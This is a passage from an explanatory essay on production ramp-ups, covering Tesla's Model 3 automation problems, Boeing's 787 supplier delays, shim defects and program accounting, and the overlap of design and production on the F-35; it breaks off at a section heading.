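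In the record week of June 2018, GA4 built about 1,000 Model 3s, roughly 20% of the total, and Tesla would have missed its target without them. But GA3, the line that Tesla had over-automated, still built the other 4,000. In July, Tesla expected GA3 to reach 5,000 a week "soon" on its own, but in the third quarter the two lines together averaged less than that.

### Why people could do the work

Tesla said the trouble with its robots was downtime and density, but it did not explain why people had less trouble with either. One general reason is that a simple robot moves its tool to a programmed position whether or not the part is there. If a cable has sagged or a bracket sits a few millimetres to one side, the robot misses it unless engineers have added a camera, a better fixture or a routine for that case. A worker can see where the part is and adjust.

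This fits the list of what stayed automated. Stamping, welding and painting deal with stiff metal that fixtures can hold in the same place every time. Much more can go wrong in carrying hundreds of different parts to a moving line. But the distinction is not absolute, since Tesla also had robots install seats, wheels and instrument panels and considered this a success. It chose those jobs partly because they are hard on workers' bodies.

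Manual and automated lines also fail differently. When a worker falls behind, a colleague can help, and a supervisor can add a second person to the station for the next shift. When a lifter stops, it may block the next part until a technician arrives. A manual line is also easier to expand in small steps. Tesla could start one semi-automated module line while still setting up the next, and a fault in one did not stop the others.

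Workers' largest advantage over robots during a ramp is probably that they can switch to a new process faster. When engineers find a better order of work, they can show it to a crew before the next shift. Changing an automated station may mean new fixtures, new software and another round of commissioning, and the station makes nothing in the meantime. Early in a ramp the process changes every week, so these delays recur. They matter much less once the process has settled, and then a robot's consistency and low labour cost become useful.

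### How much automation was too much

In the May 2018 letter, Musk and his finance chief, Deepak Ahuja, told shareholders that Tesla had made "a mistake by adding too much automation too quickly", but they also called the automation effort "very successful" in the vast majority of Model 3 production. Three months later, Tesla said that stamping, welding, painting, powertrain assembly and battery-pack assembly were still highly automated.

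Both claims can be true, because a serial line runs only as fast as its slowest step. Tesla replaced robots in only two of fewer than 50 steps of general assembly, along with portions of the module line and part of the parts delivery. A factory can automate more than 90% of its steps successfully and still run at a tenth of its planned rate. Automation could therefore have caused the delay even though most of it worked, and the delay is poor evidence against automating welding or paint.

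The stronger evidence for over-automation is that both major bottlenecks arose in newly automated stages, and that output rose in both after Tesla put people back. GA4 is the closest thing to a test of a conventional line, and it worked quickly. But by the time Tesla built it, the company had been making the same car for most of a year and had solved many of the problems with parts and design. A conventional line in July 2017 would not have had that advantage, and it would still have had to wait for modules.

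Nearly all of this evidence comes from Tesla, which had reason to present the trouble as temporary. In November 2017 it told shareholders that there were "no fundamental problems" with any of its production processes, but a few sentences later it reported that it was redesigning half of its module line.

General assembly was also a poor place to take the risk. Tesla put the cost of this stage, excluding components, at about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, and found that GA4 cost roughly as much per car as GA3. At the starting price of 49,000 dollars in the third quarter of 2018 and a gross margin of 20%, a car would cost about 39,000 dollars to build, including about 1,200 for general assembly. Robots that halved the assembly cost would save some 150 million dollars a year at 5,000 cars a week. A week's output would earn about 49 million dollars in gross profit, so losing three weeks of output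 would cancel about a year of savings. Tesla's actual loss was smaller, because most buyers waited for their cars.

Tesla retreated from full automation but still wanted it to "take back over" eventually. Yet it planned the Shanghai factory with a much simpler layout than Fremont's and expected to spend less than half as much capital per unit of capacity.

### What the delay cost

A new factory incurs costs such as depreciation, supervisors and floor space in full from the start, and a slow ramp spreads them over few cars. In August 2017, Tesla expected the Model 3 to earn a positive gross margin by the fourth quarter. Tesla (2018) instead reported a negative margin for that quarter and forecast another. The table shows how the margin and the company's cash changed.

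| Quarter | Cash at the end | Cash from operations | Model 3 gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2017 | $3.5 billion | −$301 million | Below break-even |
| Q4 2017 | $3.4 billion | +$510 million | Negative |
| Q1 2018 | $2.7 billion | −$398 million | Negative |
| Q2 2018 | $2.2 billion | −$130 million | Slightly positive |
| Q3 2018 | $3.0 billion | +$1.39 billion | Above 20% |
| Q4 2018 | $3.7 billion | +$1.23 billion | Above 20% |

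Tesla's cash fell by 1.3 billion dollars in nine months, after it had issued 1.8 billion dollars in notes in August 2017. Much of the money went on machines that Tesla would have bought anyway, so the fall isn't a clean measure of the delay's effect. But because of the delay, Tesla lost income from cars that should have been paying for those machines, and it cut its spending in response. In February 2018 it expected to invest slightly more that year than the 3.4 billion dollars it had invested in 2017, but by August it expected to invest slightly less than 2.5 billion. It made this cut by getting more output from its existing lines instead of building new ones, which also slowed its progress towards making 10,000 cars a week.

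Tesla also moved workers from the Model S and Model X to the Model 3, and held output of the older cars to 22,137 in the fourth quarter of 2017. Chipmakers saw a similar effect when engineers left existing processes to debug new ones, although Tesla's orders for the older cars were near a record and it drew down its inventory to meet them.

Tesla published percentage changes in labour hours per Model 3, but not the hours themselves. Hours per car fell by more than 30% between the second and third quarters of 2018. Between the midpoints of those quarters, cumulative output grew from about 27,000 cars to about 68,000, or 1.3 doublings, for which an 80% learning curve would predict a fall of 26%. So Tesla learned at about the usual rate or a little faster over those months. It also reported a fall of about 65% over the second half of the year, when the same curve would predict only about a third.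 One explanation is that Tesla measured from late June, when it was using an exceptional amount of labour to get past 5,000 cars a week. If so, the lower average in the following quarter reflects what Tesla could do with a normal workforce.

Rework is the hardest cost to measure because Tesla did not say how many cars it had to repair after assembly. It credited part of its third-quarter margin to a fall in its scrap rate. It also said that quality had not suffered and that GA4's cars were as good as GA3's. At the end of June, 11,166 Model 3s were on their way to customers, more than two weeks of output at the record rate. Tesla attributed this to the surge in production at the end of the quarter.

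Buyers had to wait for the standard version, which Tesla had planned in August 2017 to sell for 35,000 dollars from that November. In October 2018, the cheapest Model 3 cost 46,000 dollars, but fewer than 20% of the 455,000 reservations that Tesla had reported in August 2017 had been cancelled. Holding back variants also helped the ramp. Tesla waited until production approached 5,000 cars a week before adding all-wheel drive, a rough version of the rule that a firm should freeze its process while it is still learning.

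### Six months late against a stretch target

A defender of Tesla can argue that a six-month slip was a good result because the target was never realistic, and was useful because it was unrealistic. *Tesla Actually Soared Far Higher Than Previously Reported Production Goals* (Morris, 2018) noted that Tesla went from 260 Model 3s in the third quarter of 2017 to 53,239 a year later, within its forecast for the quarter. After the first quarter of 2018, the company claimed the fastest growth of any carmaker in the modern era. A year after its first car, the Texas plant described earlier had reported 3,000 cars a week, while the Model 3 lines had managed 5,031 in one week.

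Targets can also influence suppliers. EVANNEX's *Elon Musk*, a post on the February 2017 investor call, reports that Tesla was telling suppliers to prepare for 1,000 cars a week in July, 2,000 in August and 4,000 in September. Even if these were rates for the end of each month, a steady increase would have produced more than 20,000 cars by the end of September. By August, Tesla was publicly forecasting just over 1,500 for the same period. It seems to have given suppliers the higher figures so that they would be ready early and no late part would hold up the line. A supplier that had planned for the real ramp might have been too slow for the jump in June 2018.

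This defence works for the schedule that Tesla gave suppliers but much less well for the one it gave shareholders. Tesla told shareholders it was confident of building 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 "based on our preparedness at this time", rather than calling this a stretch goal. It said so with two months left in a quarter in which it built only 260 Model 3s. It also planned its spending and margins around that date. As for the growth record, growth rates look high for a product that starts from almost nothing, and Tesla's claim was about its total output, most of which was still the Model S and Model X that quarter.

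The early launch date may also have affected the factory. Tesla began building Model 3 prototypes in early February 2017, while it was installing the production equipment, and started production in July. Five months left little time for a pilot run, which might have shown that two zones of the module line needed a redesign. Tesla found this out after it had begun delivering cars, so some work that another carmaker would have done before the first sale became part of the ramp. A later launch would have made the ramp look shorter and the slip smaller, but customers might not have received their cars any sooner.

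## Boeing's 787 and unfinished work passed down the line

Tesla's worst bottlenecks were in its own factories, where its engineers could tear out a line and rebuild it. Boeing gave most of the work on the 787, a long-range airliner with a fuselage and wings made largely of carbon fibre, to partner companies on several continents. When the partners fell behind, they sent unfinished fuselage sections to Boeing's assembly hall, and the first customer received its aircraft 40 months late. Boeing later built as many as 14 a month, but in late 2026 it was building 8.

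### The plan for quick final assembly

Boeing launched the 787 in April 2004 with an order for 50 from the Japanese airline ANA, and planned the first delivery for May 2008. According to Sodhi and Tang's chapter *Application* (2012), Boeing had lost market share to Airbus in the late 1990s and had to choose between competing on cost and competing on value. The chapter is a later version of Tang and Joshua Zimmerman's 2009 case study, *Managing New Product Development and Supply Chain Risks*.

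Tang and Zimmerman describe how Boeing hoped to pay for a more ambitious aircraft by having about 50 main partners design and build large sections of it. Boeing wanted to cut development from six years to four and its cost from $10 billion to $6 billion. The partners would manage their own suppliers and be paid only after Boeing delivered the first aircraft. Mitsubishi made the wings in Japan, Alenia made parts of the central fuselage in Italy, and Vought made the rear fuselage in South Carolina. The sections would arrive in Everett, Washington, with wiring, pipes and insulation already installed, so that Boeing could join them in about three days instead of a month.

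The plan had advantages, because a mechanic can work far more easily in an open section on a stand than in a closed fuselage, and partners could work in parallel. But Boeing was relying on companies that were often making a type of part for the first time. Tang said in SupplyChainBrain's *Building Boeing's Dreamliner* that Boeing had designed a tiered system like the one Toyota had spent 50 years refining. The payment rule also gave partners little reason to finish early, since everyone's payment depended on when the slowest partner finished.

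Three years before the launch, John Hart-Smith, a senior engineer in Boeing's research unit, warned the company about this strategy. His paper for a company symposium in St. Louis, *Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001), argued that a firm cannot keep making more profit from less and less of its product. One measure he criticized was return on net assets, which is profit divided by the value of what a company owns. Suppose a firm with 10 billion dollars of assets makes a profit of 1 billion, a return of 10%. If it sells 6 billion of its factories and loses half its profit with them, its return rises to 0.5 / 4 = 12.5%.

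Hart-Smith also expected the work left to the main manufacturer to be the least profitable. Final assembly earns little, while suppliers keep the profitable spare-parts business, get free technical help when they struggle, and can expect the main manufacturer to buy them out if they fail. In 2009 Boeing bought Vought's South Carolina operation for $580 million and forgave Vought $422 million in advances.

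Engineers and managers at the symposium received the paper well, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003), but Boeing's leadership took a different course. Outsourcing did not make trouble inevitable, since Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared its use at Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing and found results from very successful to severely delayed. Boeing combined outsourcing with a new material, a new division of design work and a short schedule, so it is impossible to tell from the 787 how much damage outsourcing would have done alone.

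### What arrived in Everett

Boeing showed the first 787 to the public on 8 July 2007. It looked finished, but many of its systems were missing and temporary fasteners held much of it together. Permanent fasteners were scarce, and Quality Digest blames Boeing for failing to anticipate that risk. Each temporary fastener adds work later, because a mechanic must find it, remove it, check the hole and install the right part, often with equipment now in the way.

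That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the first aircraft had reached the factory with tens of thousands of parts missing. Partners had also sent sections without complete records of which jobs they had finished, so Boeing's mechanics had to work out what was in the aircraft before they could complete it. Some supplier sections did not fit together, according to CJR, which cites a newspaper column on Boeing's outsourcing. For instance, there was a gap of about 0.3 inches on one side between the nose and the section behind it.

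Boeing had accepted unfinished sections because it wanted to keep the programme moving and expected its experienced workforce to catch up. The dates it then announced show how poorly it could judge the remaining work.

| Announced | First delivery now expected | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | May 2008 | Original plan |
| October 2007 | Late 2008 | Parts shortages and work out of sequence |
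| January 2008 | Early 2009 | Start-up trouble in the factory and at suppliers |
| April 2008 | Third quarter of 2009 | Unfinished supplier work and rework |
| December 2008 | First quarter of 2010 | A strike and wrongly installed fasteners |
| August 2009 | Fourth quarter of 2010 | Reinforcing the join between wing and fuselage |
| August 2010 | Early 2011 | A late engine for flight tests |
| January 2011 | Third quarter of 2011 | A fire on a test aircraft |

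From October 2007 to August 2009, the scheduled first delivery stayed about 14 months away. Logistics Manager's *What are the risks* reported that, despite the early delays, Boeing planned to deliver 109 aircraft by the end of 2009, only three fewer than it first planned. Boeing delivered none until September 2011, when ANA received the first.

If each announced delivery period is taken at its midpoint, the first three postponements delayed delivery by about 15 months, and Boeing blamed them mainly on the supply chain and unfinished work. The strike and the fasteners added about 6 months, the wing join 9, and the engine and the fire about another 9. Travelled work (tasks left unfinished at one stage and done later, out of sequence) therefore directly explains more than a third of the 40 months. It may explain more, because Boeing could not test the structure properly or fly the aircraft until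 mechanics had finished that work. The weakness at the wing join was discovered only in 2009 and would have caused a delay under any supply arrangement.

### One bracket on its way down the line

The extra labour caused by travelled work is easiest to see in a single task. Suppose a partner's mechanic is due to install a bracket that holds a wire bundle against the wall of the rear fuselage. The bracket is late, so the partner ships the section without it. In Everett, another crew installs insulation and an air duct over the empty spot before the bracket arrives. The labour hours in the table are invented.

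| Step | At the partner's plant | In Everett |
|---|---|---|
| Find the missing job in the records and confirm it on the aircraft | 0 | 2 |
| Write and approve a new work order | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the duct and insulation | 0 | 3 |
| Fit the bracket | 1 | 2 |
| Inspect it | 0.5 | 1 |
| Put the duct and insulation back | 0 | 3 |
| Test the disturbed systems again | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 15 |

Fitting the bracket late takes ten times as much labour, although the mechanic who fits it needs only an hour more. If the aircraft moves to the next station before anyone has time to fit it, another crew may add a wall panel and a row of seats, which someone must then remove as well. Every removal can also damage a good part.

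Most travelled jobs are probably easier than this one, so suppose they take five times as long on average. Suppose also that partners do 20,000 hours of work on each aircraft and that Boeing needs only 1,000 hours to join the sections. If partners leave 2% of their work undone, they pass on 400 hours of tasks, which take 2,000 hours in Everett and raise final assembly from 1,000 hours to 3,000.

On a conventional line where partners do 11,000 hours of work and final assembly takes 10,000, the same 2% adds 1,100 hours to final assembly, an increase of 11%. Boeing made final assembly so small that it had little capacity to absorb anyone else's mistakes. Hiring helps only up to a point, because few people fit inside a fuselage section at once and new staff must learn jobs that the partner's staff were supposed to practise. Meanwhile, the partner misses the repetition that would have made it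 more efficient.

Sending an unfinished section down the line can still be the right choice, because holding it back for one late bracket could idle hundreds of people. But if the final line can't finish the extra jobs as fast as they arrive, the backlog grows with every aircraft, like the queue of faulty robots at the repair bench in the invented factory.

### The climb to 10 and then 14 a month

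Boeing spent heavily to regain control. It sent engineers to suppliers, bought the South Carolina plants that made and joined the rear and middle fuselage, and opened a second final-assembly line beside them in 2011. Crews in separate hangars finished and modified dozens of early aircraft, partly to add design changes that came out of testing.

In August 2009, before the 787 had flown, Boeing said it would be building 10 a month in late 2013. It met that target. A battery problem grounded the fleet and stopped deliveries for several months that year, but the factory kept building planes. The table shows the deliveries Boeing reported and the production rates it announced.

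| Year | Delivered | Average per month | Announced production rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3 | – | Early ramp |
| 2012 | 46 | 3.8 | 5 by the end of the year |
| 2013 | 65 | 5.4 | 10 by the end of the year |
| 2014 | 114 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 2015 | 135 | 11.3 | 10 |
| 2016 | 137 | 11.4 | 12 |
| 2017 | 136 | 11.3 | 12 |
| 2018 | 145 | 12.1 | 12 |
| 2019 | 158 | 13.2 | 14 |
| 2020 | 53 | 4.4 | 14, then cut in steps |
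| 2021 | 14 | 1.2 | 5, then about 2 |
| 2022 | 31 | 2.6 | Below 5 |
| 2023 | 73 | 6.1 | 5 by the end of the year |
| 2024 | 51 | 4.3 | 5 or fewer |
| 2025 | 88 | 7.3 | 5, rising to 7 by the third quarter |
| 2026, to October | 73 | 7.3 | 8 |

Boeing could sustain these rates. It averaged 9.5 deliveries a month in 2014, when the announced rate was 10, and 13.2 in 2019, when it was 14. But it still had travelled work when it first reached 10 a month. In early 2014 the South Carolina plant was sending incomplete middle sections to Everett, and Boeing brought in contract workers to catch up.

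Much of the delay came before the first delivery, which was planned for 49 months after launch and slipped by 40 months, about 80% of the planned time. Boeing had planned to deliver 112 aircraft in the 20 months to the end of 2009. It delivered its 112th in late 2013, four years late but only 27 months after the first. The 27-month figure understates the length of the ramp, because Boeing had been assembling 787s since 2007 and had a stock of nearly finished ones to deliver. Measured from the start of final assembly, the climb to 10 a month took more than six years.

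### What the early aircraft cost

Boeing uses program accounting, in which it estimates the average cost of an aircraft over a large batch, called the accounting quantity. When it delivers an aircraft, it records that average as the expense instead of the aircraft's actual cost. Early aircraft cost more than the average, and Boeing records the excess as inventory, called deferred production cost. Later aircraft should cost less than the average and bring the balance back to zero.

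Suppose that a batch has only four aircraft, which cost 400, 250, 200 and 150 million dollars to build. The average is 250 million.

| Aircraft | Actual cost | Cost charged | Deferred balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 million | $250 million | $150 million |
| 2 | $250 million | $250 million | $150 million |
| 3 | $200 million | $250 million | $100 million |
| 4 | $150 million | $250 million | 0 |

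If a company expects its aircraft to cost an average of 250 million each and sells them for 300 million, it reports a profit of 50 million on every one, including the first, which cost 400 million to build. It defers the costs above the average, and this deferred balance stops growing only when the cost of building one more aircraft falls to the average. The method spreads costs over a long programme, but the early profits depend on a forecast.

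In October 2011 Boeing set the 787's accounting quantity at 1,100 aircraft and expected the deferred balance to peak at about 20 billion dollars. Its annual report for 2015 put the balance at 28.5 billion, its highest year-end level, or roughly 79 million dollars for each of the 363 aircraft delivered by then. Part of the overshoot came from Boeing's decision in 2013 to raise the accounting quantity to 1,300, which added cheaper future aircraft to the batch, lowered the expected average cost and so deferred more of the early cost.

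The balance started to fall in 2016. By the end of 2019, after another 576 deliveries, it was 18.7 billion dollars. Those aircraft had recovered about a third of the peak, or some 17 million dollars each. The balance excludes research and tooling costs, which Boeing counted separately, and the first three test aircraft, which Boeing judged unsaleable in 2009 and charged to research at about 2.5 billion dollars.

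A slow ramp adds financing costs to the cost of the delay, since Boeing had to finance these aircraft for years before later ones repaid the money. Repayment also depended on building aircraft at a high rate for a long time, and that high-rate production ended in 2020.

### Gaps thinner than a coin

The 787's fuselage is made of carbon-fibre barrels nearly six metres across, and two barrels never match perfectly where they meet. Mechanics fill the gaps with thin pieces called shims. Boeing's specification limits any unfilled gap to 0.005 inches, about 0.13 millimetres. If a gap is wider, the bolts bend the two surfaces slightly as they pull them together, which stresses the structure in every flight and may age it early.

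In August 2020 Boeing took eight 787s out of service. At one join in the rear fuselage they had shims of the wrong size and an inner skin that was not smooth enough. The join would have been strong enough with either fault alone, but not with both. Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), saw no immediate danger in the rest of the fleet. Wider inspections then found other faults, including excessive gaps in the horizontal tail and near the nose, and out-of-specification titanium parts from an Italian supply chain.

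Boeing stopped deliveries in the autumn of 2020, resumed them briefly in the spring of 2021, and stopped again that May. The next delivery came on 10 August 2022. An immature line explains the troubles of 2007 but not these defects, because the factory had by then been running for more than a decade and had delivered almost 1,000 aircraft. Inspections had not caught the defects. The undelivered aircraft acted as a long buffer between the fault and its discovery, and all of them needed checking.

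Boeing had about 120 undelivered 787s by the middle of 2022. To repair a join, mechanics had to remove parts of the finished interior, measure the gap, fit new shims and put everything back. The missing shim was like the bracket in the example, with a complete aircraft built over it. Boeing still had about 25 of the older aircraft in stock at the end of 2024, more than two years after deliveries resumed.

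Slow production left plant and staff underused. Boeing estimated the resulting abnormal production costs at about 1 billion dollars and later raised the estimate to 2.8 billion. At the end of 2021 it also recorded a loss of about 3.5 billion dollars on the programme, largely for compensation to customers. Under program accounting, this loss meant Boeing no longer expected revenue from the remaining aircraft in the batch to cover their costs, including the costs it had deferred.

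The FAA also stopped letting Boeing certify each new 787 as fit to fly and did the inspections itself. It did not give Boeing back full authority until July 2026, according to Boeing's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

### How much of the fall was weak demand

Boeing began planning to cut 787 output before the pandemic and before anyone reported the gaps. In October 2019 it said it would cut production from 14 a month to 12 in late 2020 because orders were weak, especially from China. In January 2020 it lowered the planned rate to 10. After airlines stopped flying most international routes, it cut the plan in several steps to 5 a month. Boeing openly attributed only the last cut, from 5 to about 2 in 2021, to defects.

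The production rate fell by 12 aircraft a month in total. Weak orders before the pandemic account for 4 of those, the pandemic for about 5 and defects for 3. The cut from 6 to 5 a month came in December 2020, when deliveries had already stopped and finished aircraft were filling Boeing's airfields, so defects may have caused part of that cut too. On this count, defects caused between a quarter and a third of the fall.

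Deliveries give a second estimate of the defects' effect. At its 2019 pace, Boeing would have delivered 316 aircraft in 2020 and 2021 together. It delivered 67, a shortfall of 249. This estimate assumes that without the defects, Boeing would have delivered 13 aircraft in the fourth quarter of 2020, as it did in the third, instead of 4, and 60 in 2021, or 5 a month, instead of 14. The defects then account for 9 + 46 = 55 aircraft, about 22% of the shortfall. At 6 a month in 2021, the share rises to 27%.

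Even this may overstate the defects' effect in those two years. Boeing had delivered only 7 aircraft in the second quarter of 2020, before the problem became public, because airlines did not want them or could not collect them. Some airlines would have refused deliveries in 2021 as well.

Demand returned as travel recovered. By 2022 airlines were waiting for aircraft that Boeing had already built, and that December United Airlines ordered 100 more. Weak demand had caused most of the initial fall, but it cannot explain why Boeing still delivered only 51 aircraft in 2024. The low production rate probably also made it harder to increase output again. Boeing had closed the Everett line in 2021, suppliers had reduced capacity, and aircraft makers lose experience when output drops, as Benkard found with the Lockheed TriStar.

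### Back to 8 a month

In November 2022 Boeing planned to raise 787 production to 5 a month by the end of 2023 and 10 a month in 2025 or 2026. It met the first target, then slipped below 5 in 2024 when parts ran short. That year it told the FAA that staff might have skipped some electrical checks where the wings join the fuselage, and the agency investigated whether workers had falsified the records. Airways (2025) reported from Boeing's results that production reached a steady 7 a month in the third quarter of 2025. Boeing declared it stable at 8 in the second quarter of 2026.

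The move to 8 did not go entirely smoothly. GE Aerospace fell behind on engines early in 2026, and Holve (2026), in *787 Instability Threatens Program's Ramp-Up Timeline and Boeing's Broader Commercial Aircraft Deliveries*, found that output slipped below the target rate in the first quarter. Deliveries held up at first because Boeing could still hand over stored aircraft. By the time the engine supply improved, most of those aircraft were gone and business-class seats had become the constraint on deliveries.

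The engine shortage cut the number of aircraft that left the factory, whereas an aircraft without approved seats can leave the factory and then wait. Riyadh Air received its first 787s in June, according to Boeing, after the finished aircraft had waited for their seats to be certified. The invented robot factory had the same gap between robots built and robots accepted.

Boeing handled the shortages of 2026 differently from those of 2007. In April it slowed the production system for several days so that suppliers could catch up, and its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that Boeing would move production forward only when the system and the suppliers were ready. The slowdown immediately reduced output but kept work in sequence, which the 787's first years suggest is usually cheaper.

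Boeing's target date for building 10 a month still slipped from late 2026 to 2027. In June, CAPA's *Boeing continuing to target between 90 and 100 deliveries of 787 aircraft* (2026) quoted Ortberg as saying that the engine recovery had to come first and that this would be "late in the year". On 17 July Boeing (2026) was still preparing to reach 10 a month before the end of 2026. By September, CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9* reported that the increase was planned for 2027. Boeing also expects a second assembly building in South Carolina that year, but the building will not increase the supply of engines or seats.

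In its results of 27 October, Boeing (2026) described the programme as stable at 8 a month, but deliveries varied. AviationPros' *Boeing's Max Deliveries Fall To Lowest Count in a Year* (2026) lists 10 in July, 4 in August, 8 in September and 11 in October, for a total of 73 in ten months, compared with 66 in the same months of 2025. Production at 8 a month would have given 80. Boeing kept its target of 90 to 100 for the year, which required 17 to 27 more in November and December, a faster pace than the average of 7.3 a month so far.

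More than four years after restarting 787 deliveries in August 2022, Boeing has still not reached 10 a month, a rate the original ramp reached 27 months after the first delivery. Measured from the start of final assembly, the recovery still looks faster than the first ramp, and Boeing is doing it with one final-assembly site instead of two. Its finance chief, Jay Malave, told investors in October to expect "longer intervals between rate steps the higher we go", according to CAPA's *Boeing CFO forecasts USD2bn free cash flow for 2026* (2026). At 8 a month, Boeing was building 787s at 57% of the rate it had reached seven years earlier.

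## The F-35 and production that ran ahead of the design

Boeing found the weak join between the 787's wing and fuselage in 2009, when it was already assembling aircraft. The F-35 programme deliberately risked finding such flaws during production, and on a much larger scale. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a stealth fighter, in three versions for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed the aircraft since 2001. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), production began in 2006, but the Pentagon completed the last phase of the original development programme only in March 2024, more than a decade late.

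That month the Pentagon also approved full-rate production, the formal decision that a design is ready to be built in quantity. By then Lockheed had delivered about 1,000 jets, all in batches the Pentagon classed as low-rate production. Concurrency means building production units while still testing and changing the design.

Orders for the F-35 were close to Lockheed's full capacity even while production was labelled low-rate. Programme officials told GAO that Lockheed could build at most 156 jets a year and that current orders called for 153. Its highest annual total before 2025 was 142 deliveries, in 2021, according to Navy Times' *Lockheed delivered record 191 F-35s as it cleared out TR-3 backlog* (2026). Deliveries fell to 98 in 2023, then rose to 110 in 2024.

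### One design change, followed through the fleet

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory builds 10 jets a month, all with the same wing hinge. The hinge should last 8,000 flight hours, the life required of the F-35. In month 20, test pilots measure higher loads in hard turns than the designers had assumed, and engineers calculate that the hinge will crack after 3,000 hours. The engineers need eight months to redesign and test it, and the supplier needs another six to make new tooling and deliver, so the new hinge reaches the line in month 34.

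The factory keeps fitting the old hinge in the meantime, because it is safe for the first few years and a stoppage would idle thousands of people. By month 34 it has built 340 jets with the old part, 140 of them after everyone knew about the fault. In general,

jets to repair = monthly output × (months to find the fault + months to redesign the part + months to supply it)

At 2 jets a month, the same fault would affect only 68.

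In this example, fitting a hinge on the line takes 5 hours, but replacing one on a finished jet takes 150 because mechanics must remove panels to reach it and then restore the radar-absorbing coating. The 340 repairs therefore take 51,000 hours, and each jet is out of service during the work.

The supplier can make hinge sets for 14 jets a month, and the production line uses 10. That leaves 4 a month for repairs, so the last of the 340 jets gets its new hinges after 85 months, about seven years. Doubling the supplier's capacity would cut this to 19 months but leave the supplier with machines it doesn't need afterward. If the air force takes the hinges first, the production line would run short of them.

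Lockheed must ask permission to deliver an F-35 that doesn't fully meet the contract, through what the Pentagon calls a major variance request. GAO counted 830 different variances, of which 475 were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Aircraft in the batches delivered since 2018 have about 40 variances each. Officials told GAO that concurrency, the overlap of development and production, was largely responsible. Many of the faults turned up in durability tests, which simulate long use, when parts cracked, corroded or came loose too early.

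The programme closes a variance once the fix is on the production line and Lockheed has started repairing delivered aircraft, so a "closed" fault can remain in many jets. It can also close one by accepting the fault in return for something, such as a lower price. Officials said most variances carried little risk, but they couldn't give GAO data to support this. The details were in hundreds of separate documents, and nobody had assessed them together.

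### The case for overlapping

GAO blames much of the programme's cost growth and delay on high concurrency, meaning the overlap of development and production, and on a lack of knowledge about the design. The estimated cost of buying the fleet rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012 and $485 billion in December 2023. These figures include inflation, and officials attribute most of the latest increase to upgrades, so the effect of concurrency alone is unknown.

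The main argument for concurrency is that customers get their aircraft earlier. If the Pentagon had waited until March 2024 to start production, it would have had none of the first 1,000 jets by then. In the invented example, waiting until month 34 would save 51,000 hours of repairs but leave the air force 340 jets short. If a jet takes 40,000 hours to build, those repairs take about as much labour as building 1.3 jets. Forty such faults would add 6,000 hours per jet, or 15%, which a customer in a hurry might still accept.

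Starting production early also lets the factory learn sooner. On an 80% learning curve, the 340th jet takes about 15% of the labour of the first. Jets in service also reveal faults, and some of the F-35's variances were found during maintenance inspections. In Terwiesch and Xu's model of ramps, each design change destroys some of what the factory knows, so the learning is worth less if the design keeps changing.

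A middle course is to build slowly until testing is well advanced. At two jets a month, pilots and mechanics would still have 68 to train on by month 34, and the factory would have a fifth as many to repair. However, it would reach its full rate later. GAO similarly recommends finding and controlling design risks before committing to large production investments.

Concurrency is easiest to defend when an aircraft with an outdated part can still do its job. By the early 2020s the F-35 could do so for many missions, despite its open variances, but the next upgrade changed this.

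### Finished jets without working software

Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, is a $1.9 billion set of computers and software that gives the F-35 more processing power and memory. The aircraft needs it for many of the features in Block 4, a larger package of new weapons, sensors and other improvements. Lockheed put the new hardware into production jets before the upgrade was ready.

GAO describes three problems. The main processor's design was immature, so the supplier delivered too few processors, and they came late and with defects. A new set of cameras and sensors that gives the pilot a view all around the aircraft was still in testing and would not be complete until 2026. The software was unstable. Test pilots found that it did not start up reliably, and it also had trouble with the radar and cockpit displays. By July 2025 officials considered the processor problem solved, but the software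 and sensors were still delaying the upgrade.

The US services would not take aircraft without TR-3, so they stopped accepting new jets for a year, until July 2024 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Lockheed kept the line running and parked the jets at its own sites. The programme office worried that more than 100 might soon be parked there, where one accident could damage many at once.

In July 2024 the programme started accepting jets that could not fight, so for a time the newest F-35s were less useful in war than the older ones. The services used them for training. The Pentagon paid most of the price of each jet but withheld about $5 million, to be released in stages as Lockheed showed, for instance, that the weapons worked. By May 2025 the services had accepted 174 jets on these terms, so the Pentagon was holding at most about $870 million.

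### What GAO counts as late

GAO compares the date on which the government accepts an aircraft with the date in the contract.

| Delivered by the contractor | Number | Late | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 2023 | 98 | 89 | 61 days |
| Aircraft, 2024 | 110 | 110 | 238 days |
| Engines, 2024 | 123 | 123 | 155 days |

The 2024 aircraft were late by a total of about 26,000 days, so customers lost about 72 years of service from them. But the rise in the average delay from 61 days in 2023 to 238 in 2024 exaggerates how much performance worsened, because the averages count an aircraft only once the government accepts it. A jet due in October 2023 and accepted in August 2024 counts only in the 2024 average, as about 300 days late. The jets parked in late 2023 had already missed their delivery dates, so the 2023 average left out some of the worst delays.

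Pratt & Whitney makes the engines, and its average delay rose from 68 days in 2023 to 155 in 2024. According to GAO, this had not yet held up aircraft production. One plausible reason is that the aircraft were running even later, so the engines still arrived before they were needed.

Programme officials said TR-3 was the main cause of late aircraft in 2024. To that extent, the delay came from the Pentagon refusing jets that workers had already built, rather than from assembly. But the underlying fault was in development, and the inspectors were right to refuse the aircraft if the computers did not start reliably.

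Parts shortages also disrupted assembly. In February 2025, Lockheed was storing 52 jets that were waiting for parts because the line had no room for them. The Pentagon's contract agency counted more than 4,000 parts shortages in the final stage of production, twice the historic average, and about 1,600 of these involved TR-3 hardware. The flap on the front of the wing, which Lockheed makes itself, was repeatedly in short supply. GAO also found that shortages led mechanics to do work outside its assigned station, a problem Boeing's suppliers had also caused on the 787.

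### Fees for late aircraft

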